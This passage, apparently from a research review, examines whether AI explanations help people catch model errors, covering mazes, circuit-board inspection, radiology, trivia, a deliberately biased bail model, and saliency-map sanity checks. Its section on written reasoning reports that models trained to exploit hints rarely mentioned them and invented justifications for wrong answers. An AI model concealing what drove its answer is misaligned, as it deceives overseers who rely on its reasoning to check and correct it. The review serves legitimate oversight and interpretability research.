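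Explanations made little difference in the 2024 analysis. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in experiments with explanations and 0.65 in those without. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the figures were −0.25 and −0.21. Neither difference between experiments with and without explanations was significant.

In the 2026 update, by contrast, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The analysis measured how much better people did with AI than without it, and following a stronger model more often raises that figure even if people accept more of its mistakes. It did not separate right advice from wrong, so it doesn't show whether generative AI's explanations help people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues reported no link between explanations and performance relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone.

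The result also comes from comparing different experiments, which differed in more than their explanations. Gains over people alone were largest where the AI outperformed the people, which it did mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. If researchers tend to add explanations to such tasks, explanations will be associated with larger gains even if they don't cause them. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature of the experiments separately, so they could not rule this out. They also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. Some of the experiments measured speed or creative quality rather than whether people could spot a wrong answer.

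A fairer test of explanations compares people who saw AI advice with an explanation to people in the same experiment who saw the advice alone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes 11 such comparisons, with 999 observations. The average benefit of adding an explanation was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so it could have been zero. People with explained advice did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI, so most of that gain seems to have come from the advice rather than the explanation.

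Their unusually broad definition of an explanation included a displayed confidence score. By that definition, everyone who had the model's help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments saw an explanation, so those experiments could not contribute to the estimate of 0.07. The experiments are separate evidence for much the same conclusion.

A larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), also found only a small benefit from adding explanations to advice. It covered 27 articles and 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. The benefit did not depend significantly on whether the explanation scored parts of the input, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the output.

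These analyses measured accuracy, not acceptance of wrong advice, so they cannot confirm that explanations generally make people worse at catching errors. The average effect can also be near zero when some explanations help and others harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated from the variation among their 11 comparisons that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Some of that range may depend on whether an explanation lets people check the answer themselves, which highlighted words and persuasive paragraphs usually don't.

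## Mazes and factory inspection: explanations that let people check the answer

People can check a path drawn through a maze by tracing it from entrance to exit. If the path crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations that people can check this way can lead them to accept fewer wrong answers. Its five studies, with 731 online participants, also tested when and why such explanations help.

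### Harder mazes, clearer paths and bigger bonuses

Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the entrance. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant made the final choice. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

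The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of three sizes: 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) and 50 by 50 (hard). The highlighted path did not clearly affect overreliance in easy and medium mazes, but in hard mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

In the second study, 170 new participants saw the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighting, but checking it meant following every step across the maze.

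In the fourth study, 114 participants solved hard mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.

The researchers' tables give differences between conditions, apparently in log-odds. A negative number means people accepted fewer wrong answers. With a difference of −1.74, for example, someone who accepted 50% of the AI's wrong answers in one condition would accept about 15% in the other.

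| Change | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no path | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
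| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |
| Adding a highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |

The third study was a small exploratory test of how far overreliance could fall. If the AI's path crossed a wall, the display coloured the rest of the path blue. The 15 people shown this display accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, but each saw only about three. The display is also unrealistic, because a program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer without a person's help.

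### Overreliance as a choice about effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort, so people tend to accept unless checking is easy enough or a correct answer is valuable enough. On this view, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as the task itself. Checking an argument about an LSAT question, for instance, requires reasoning through much of the question anyway.

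The researchers don't give a formula, but a simple one shows how the choice works. Let p again be the model's accuracy, h the person's accuracy alone, v the effort of checking an answer, s the effort of solving the task and r the value of a correct answer, measured in the same units as effort. Someone who accepts everything is right p of the time. Someone who checks every answer perfectly, and solves the task herself when the answer fails, is right p + (1−p)h of the time and spends v + (1−p)s in effort on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

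r(1−p)h > v + (1−p)s.

A highlighted path lowers v and a bonus raises r, and both reduced overreliance. In the mazes, perfect checking would have raised accuracy from 80% to about 97%, assuming people were as good at the mazes the AI got wrong as at the others. The formula also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time instead of 80%, checking catches a tenth as many mistakes, but each check takes the same effort.

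The bonus study is the best evidence that people were choosing whether to check the AI's answers. Paying them more helped, which it would not have done if they had accepted wrong answers only because the hard mazes were beyond them. The fifth study tested how much 76 participants valued the explanations. They could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, worth ten cents at most, or get an explanation as well and earn fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

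The evidence from easy mazes is weaker. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six of their test solvers got it right, so participants probably accepted few wrong answers even without a path. The path may have made no difference because there was little overreliance to reduce.

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar theory on questions about Wikipedia passages. They highlighted the AI's answer in passages of one or five paragraphs, but ended both studies early because the effects looked small. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming. Even so, the main support for the theory comes from a task the researchers chose after another had failed to show the effect.

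In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Explanations based on input features reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if people can check a path without knowing the right exit, but can judge a list of important features only when they already have some idea of the right answer.

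### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Solving a maze may require searching every corridor, but checking an answer only requires following one path. They compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

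Checking an AI's answers saves effort only if v, the effort of checking an answer, is less than p·s, where p is the probability that the AI is right and s is the effort of solving the problem without it. Checking every answer and solving only the failures takes v + (1−p)s per problem on average, compared with s for solving every problem. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking must take less than 80% of the effort of solving.

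Even a poor model can help if people can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and can always tell when the AI is right, would reach 82% accuracy with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), because the AI gets some images right that the person would get wrong.

A list of important features doesn't allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI chose the north exit and reported that the exit's position and the number of open squares around it had mattered most. Even if that report were accurate, a person would still have to solve the maze to find out whether the north exit was right. The coefficients in the apartment experiments had the same limitation, because they showed how the model reached $1.5 million but not what the apartment was worth.

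Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verification for a single decision. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually caused the output. If an AI chose a maze exit by some obscure method and drew the path afterwards, the path would be an unfaithful explanation, but if it was unbroken, it would still prove that the exit was right.

Small changes to the task can make an answer much harder to check. If people are asked whether a maze has any path to the exit, seeing a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no valid one. If there are three exits and people must pick the closest, a path to one doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though people would still have to trust that there was no shorter one. No explanation can settle some questions,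 such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

Feature-based explanations sometimes expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld think this is rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and someone who notices only the bad reason may reject the answer. Even a person who correctly rejects an answer must then solve the case from scratch.

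### A suspiciously perfect table

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance, and the remaining three showed it both with and without explanations.

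The theory fits every case, but Fok and Weld don't describe a procedure for deciding which explanations enabled verification, or report that anyone judged this without knowing the results. They say that verification is a matter of degree, yet the table allows only a yes or a no. Knowing a study's results could easily have influenced judgments about borderline cases.

Two entries, both involving multiple-choice questions about long texts, show the difficulty. In one, people read written arguments and did not achieve complementary performance, and the table lists the explanations as not enabling verification. In the other, people talked with the AI and did achieve it, and the table lists the explanations as enabling verification. Asking follow-up questions may well make an answer easier to check, but a judge who didn't know the results might have put both studies in the same category.

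All five successes also come from mazes or question answering, where each problem has a definite answer. Many of the failures come from predicting outcomes such as stock prices or reoffending, so the successes and failures differ in more than whether people could check the explanations.

A better test would change only how easy an explanation is to check, within a single experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close when they presented the same paths through the same mazes as either highlighted paths or written directions. The version that was easier to check led to less overreliance. This result supports the theory more strongly than the table does.

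### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The table lists heatmaps among the explanations that do not let people check the answer. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with people doing tasks from their own jobs and found that the heatmaps helped.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, where a score below 90 suggested a defect or lesion. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heatmap of the areas the score was based on.

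Because most images showed no fault, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on sound cases and accuracy on faulty ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
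| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps cut the factory workers' average balanced error rate from 11.4% to 3.7%. Workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones than workers without them. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

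With heatmaps, the radiologists' error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.2%, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions and did not find more lesions. The whole gain came from healthy X-rays, where the published figures imply that false positives fell from about 32% to 23%. Senoner and colleagues say explanations help because people both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, but only the factory results support the claim about overruling wrong predictions.

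Whether the radiologists improved on the AI depends on the measure. Their balanced accuracy with heatmaps was slightly above the AI's 82.2%, because they found many more lesions. But they judged only about 79% of all X-rays correctly, compared with 90% for the AI alone. A hospital might still prefer the radiologists' judgments, since missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

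Both experiments provide limited evidence on wrong advice. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on just five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Many people judged each of these images, but a few unusual images could have shaped the results.

### Pointing at a defect

Like a path through a maze, a heatmap on a circuit board can let people check the AI's answer, even though it doesn't explain why the AI found an area suspicious. The heatmap marks where the AI suspects a fault, and every worker also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. If the marked area has a missing component or just a speck of dust, the worker can see that by looking at the two pictures.

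A heatmap can help a worker confirm that a board is defective, but not that it is free of defects, because the AI may have missed one. The worker would have to inspect the rest of the board to be sure.

Heatmaps also helped laypeople recruited online for the factory task, raising their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. This suggests that the task required little specialist knowledge once people knew where to look.

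A lung lesion is harder to verify. A heatmap may narrow the search, but a radiologist can look at the marked area and still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion. That could explain why the radiologists followed more of the AI's advice without becoming better at spotting its mistakes. But the experiments also differed in participants, images and heatmap software, so they can't show that the visibility of the defect caused the different results.

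The radiologists' results are closer to the usual pattern. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar displays. When people had to judge the image itself, the displays helped only if the AI was right, and they usually did not help medical experts. In one exception, a certain type of display helped experienced chess players choose their moves. Müller suggests these displays are useful when people mainly need to know where something is.

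### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. A program might make users wait before it shows them an explanation, or ask for their own answer first, as in some of the apartment experiments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance more than simply showing people explanations.

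However, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the more effective version. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it is unclear how much the measures would help a tired or reluctant reviewer.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing also made people follow the AI's correct advice less often. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful when the model makes many mistakes, or when a missed mistake does much more harm than a needless correction.

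Leaving part of the work to the user may combine the two approaches. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the missing part themselves.

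### Explanations that cite evidence

Most questions that language models answer have no path to trace, but the models can point to evidence for their answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. The highlighting resembles that on the misclassified film review, but here the highlighted sentence is enough to settle the question.

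*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Players who knew that the atomic numbers of boron and fluorine are 5 and 9 could check that the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.

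The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and even someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. This is a strong case of complementary performance, but every team saw explanations, so we can't tell from the tournament how much the explanations contributed.

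Teams abandoned their wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and they caution that better systems may have produced both better explanations and better answers. The players may have changed their minds because they recognised the right answer. The researchers judged from recordings of the games that an explanation was the deciding factor in only 4.4% of the cases where a team changed its answer. Agreement between the two AIs accounted for more than half, and the players' own knowledge for about a third.

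The researchers also compared the features of explanations for correct answers with the features players seemed to trust. Whether an explanation showed a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, predicted whether the answer was right with 76% accuracy. Players' choices followed more superficial features. Whether the explanation contained quotations was enough to predict their choices with 70% accuracy. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. Citing evidence can therefore help people find the right answer, but some players may have been responding to the quotation marks without checking whether the quoted words supported the answer.

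## Explanations that do not match how the model works

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs explanations that accurately reflect what caused its past outputs, because those causes will also shape its future ones. A trivia player who can check a quoted clue doesn't need to know how the AI actually found its answer.

Many explanations do not come from the model itself. One common method fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first and shows people the simpler model's rules. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that the simpler model has to differ from the original somewhere, because anyone with a complete and readable copy would already understand the original. People who see only the copy can't tell where it differs. They can judge whether an explanation fits what they already believe about the subject, but to judge whether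 it is faithful, they would have to compare it with the original model.

### A biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations to exploit this gap. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. The records listed 37 facts about each defendant and whether the person had fled or committed another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, which facts a model should and should not use. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and they most wanted a model to consider earlier time in jail and failures to appear in court.

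Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the model was itself a list of if-then rules, the researchers knew exactly how it worked and could show it to some participants.

There were also three explanations, each a different list of rules fitted to the model's outputs. An explanation's fidelity is the share of defendants to whom it gives the same label as the model. In the second stage, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

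| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too wide to be explained by a few unusual participants. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules. Most of them trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

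Rules that leave out race can reproduce the outputs of a model that uses race if other facts in the records are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example. Suppose every case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and using x₂ is prohibited. The model outputs yes when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation's rule is x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every case, so fidelity is 100%, even though the model uses the prohibited input and the explanation shows the other one.

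High fidelity therefore means that an explanation predicts the model's outputs on cases like those in the data. It doesn't show what the model would do if a defendant's race changed and nothing else did. The explanation's predictions could also be wrong in a place where race and the other facts were correlated differently.

The students who trusted the model were not careless, because they would have seen exactly the same list if it had really used the respectable rules. But no group judged a fair model, so we don't know how many people would have wrongly rejected one. The researchers also misled the students on purpose, so the trust rates don't measure how often an honestly made explanation leaves out something important by accident.

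In a follow-up, six other students could request different explanations of the biased model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model.

### Scrambling what a network has learned

Nobody can lay a neural network's rules beside an explanation, as Lakkaraju and Bastani could with their bail model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test attribution maps without knowing the rules. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, so a map that describes what it learned should change when the weights do. Their test has four steps:

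1. Make an attribution map of an image with a trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

By the end, the network can no longer recognise anything. If the map has barely changed, it can't have been describing what the network learned.

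| Method | How it scores each part of the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change there would change the output | Passed |
| GradCAM | How far features in the network's last convolutional layer support the answer there | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but discards negative values while working back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Failed |
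| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Mixed |

For the two methods with mixed results, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the maps no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. When the researchers included this distinction in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Someone looking at the picture would probably have missed the change. GradCAM's pass also depends somewhat on the measure used. A measure that compares the structure of images rated its maps about as stable under randomisation as those of the two methods that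 failed.

A linear model shows how an image's outline can survive in an explanation after the model's weights are scrambled. If the output is w·x, where x is the image and w the weights, the gradient is w, so scrambling the weights turns the gradient map into random noise. Gradient times input multiplies that noise by the image, which produces a speckled copy of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. An outline of a bird seems like a convincing explanation for the answer "bird" because a person would look for evidence in the same place.

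In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Passing this test shows only that a saliency map depends on the model's weights. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and likewise found that methods that left the gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambled weights.

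### Hints missing from written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning seems to show how they reached the answer. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

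In a test Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching the hints. The models came to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead.

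Other tests have produced higher figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six types of hint. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also depended strongly on the type of hint, and was lowest (35.5%) for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

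Some of this variation comes from the method of measurement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so we can't treat any one percentage as a fixed property of a model. Still, in all three studies, a considerable share of the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly, but the omission matters to an overseer if the hint decided the answer.

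A better reason for optimism is that these questions may have been too easy. Anthropic notes that its models could answer them without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may need to write down the key steps to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

### What readers notice

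Readers often miss even visible flaws in a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgment each, along with the model's reasoning. Each judgment was about a situation described in an image and text. The researchers had inserted a specific type of error into most of the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
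| No inserted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common errors in models' ordinary reasoning. An unmentioned hint is even harder to spot because it may not leave a gap in the argument. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the model.

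Readers who agreed with the verdict trusted the model more and reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less critical. Finding an error may also have led participants to disagree with the verdict, since they answered the question about errors first.

Readers also struggle to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' reasoning on school mathematics problems to see which deletions changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick which of four sentences had influenced the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test was harsh, though, since in one example the correct choice was a filler remark about going step by step, and deleting it changed the wording of what followed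 but not necessarily the solution. The result shows that people can't tell which sentences influenced later ones, which is less serious than misunderstanding why the model gave its answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps people judge answers they can't work out themselves. School graduates judged answers from R1, half of which were wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each group had 25 people.

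| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, acceptance rose only for correct answers when people saw the full reasoning. This doesn't support their conclusion that the full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The arguments in favour raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers, though by much less for incorrect ones. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

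The study's clearest evidence on faithfulness comes from the ratings. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments in favour after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. Yet people said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning.

### Checking the claims instead

Fok and Weld reply that an unfaithful explanation can still help if people can check its claims, as with the path through the maze. Someone with a textbook could check DeepSeek V3's arguments, so they could be useful regardless of where the answer came from.

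But people may show confirmation bias when they check, looking for and favouring information that supports what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer and argument from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

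Recchia and colleagues suspect that each true statement people confirmed in a wrong answer made them trust its conclusion more. People still moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, so the checking was of some use. But they ended up 73% to 74% accurate, while the model was right 75% of the time. Research questions suggested by the model did not help, and ten people who researched without seeing any AI answer scored 73%.

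Showing people the opposing case may help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an older chatbot about four problems. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw arguments for and against also accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they accepted fewer right answers than those who saw only arguments in favour. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same drawback in their pilot.

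Even perfect checking of this kind cannot show whether the model is sound. Someone who compared the respectable bail rules with the model's decisions would find that they matched for 98% of defendants, but would not learn that the model used race. Similarly, a reader could refute a false medical argument without discovering that the model chooses whatever answer a hint suggests.

Afroogh and colleagues recommend that experts test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain them to users. Such tests measure how often the model is right in the situations they include. They would miss a model's reliance on hints if no test question contained a hint or if every hint was correct. Researchers exposed this reliance by asking the same question with and without a hint they had written. An overseer who doesn't know what influenced an answer can't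 tell which part of the prompt to remove for such a comparison.

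## Flawed image classifiers: whether attribution maps reveal the fault

Someone deciding whether to release a model has to judge the whole model, not a single output. To test whether a tool helps with that, researchers need a model with a known fault. They can plant one, usually by altering the training data, and then see whether people who don't know about it can find it with the tool. Auditors of language models now use this method too, but the three main studies in this section applied it to image classifiers several years ago.

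A common fault in image classifiers is relying on a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. Such a model can score well in ordinary tests because the test images often contain the same shortcut. An attribution map seems like a good way to catch the fault, because it should highlight the tag instead of the horse.

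### Quality testers for dog-breed classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Over 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photos of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted and attribution maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The maps came from three methods: gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

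| Model | Fault | Median ratings across the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | 3 to 4 |
| Background shortcut | In training, each breed always appeared against its own background | 2 to 3 |
| Random labels | The training photos had random breed names | 1 to 2 |
| Reset layer | The last layer had random weights | Firmly rejected |
| Unfamiliar breeds | The model had never seen the breeds in the test photos | Not recommended |

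Testers relied mainly on the predicted labels rather than the attribution maps. The last three models' labels were wrong, so testers who recognised the dog breeds had enough reason to reject those models without the maps.

Only the background shortcut was a good test of the maps. Testers saw dogs against the same backgrounds as in training, such as beagles in canyons and Great Pyrenees in snow, so the labels probably revealed little about the fault. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can show a shortcut without leading people to a reliable decision.

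Whether the maps revealed the fault seems to have depended on their type. With gradient maps, the sound model's average rating was 3.88 and the shortcut model's was 2.35. With SmoothGrad, the averages were 3.77 and 1.98. But with integrated gradients, the shortcut model averaged 3.05, slightly more than the sound model's 2.81. Two of the three methods may have helped people tell the models apart, but Adebayo and colleagues don't describe a group that saw the labels without maps, so we can't calculate how much the maps helped.

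They also caution that testers may have relied on labels because they knew the dogs' breeds. People checking a model in a field they know nothing about could not do that.

### Confirming a suspected fault and finding an unknown one

A second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), begins with an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. If she suspected the tag, she could choose X-rays that contain it and check whether the maps highlight it. Otherwise, she might never look at those X-rays.

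The researchers trained models to associate one class with a visual signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to images of other classes switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. Only one of two randomly assigned groups knew that the models might rely on such signals.

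Some participants saw only the predicted labels. Others also saw either SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced an output, or results from an interpretability tool called TCAV. To use TCAV, someone first collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the model's activations that separates these images from others, then measures how much moving in that direction would raise the score for a given class.

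| Shown with the labels | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. People who had attribution maps were undecided, with a median rating of 3, even when they knew about the possible signals.

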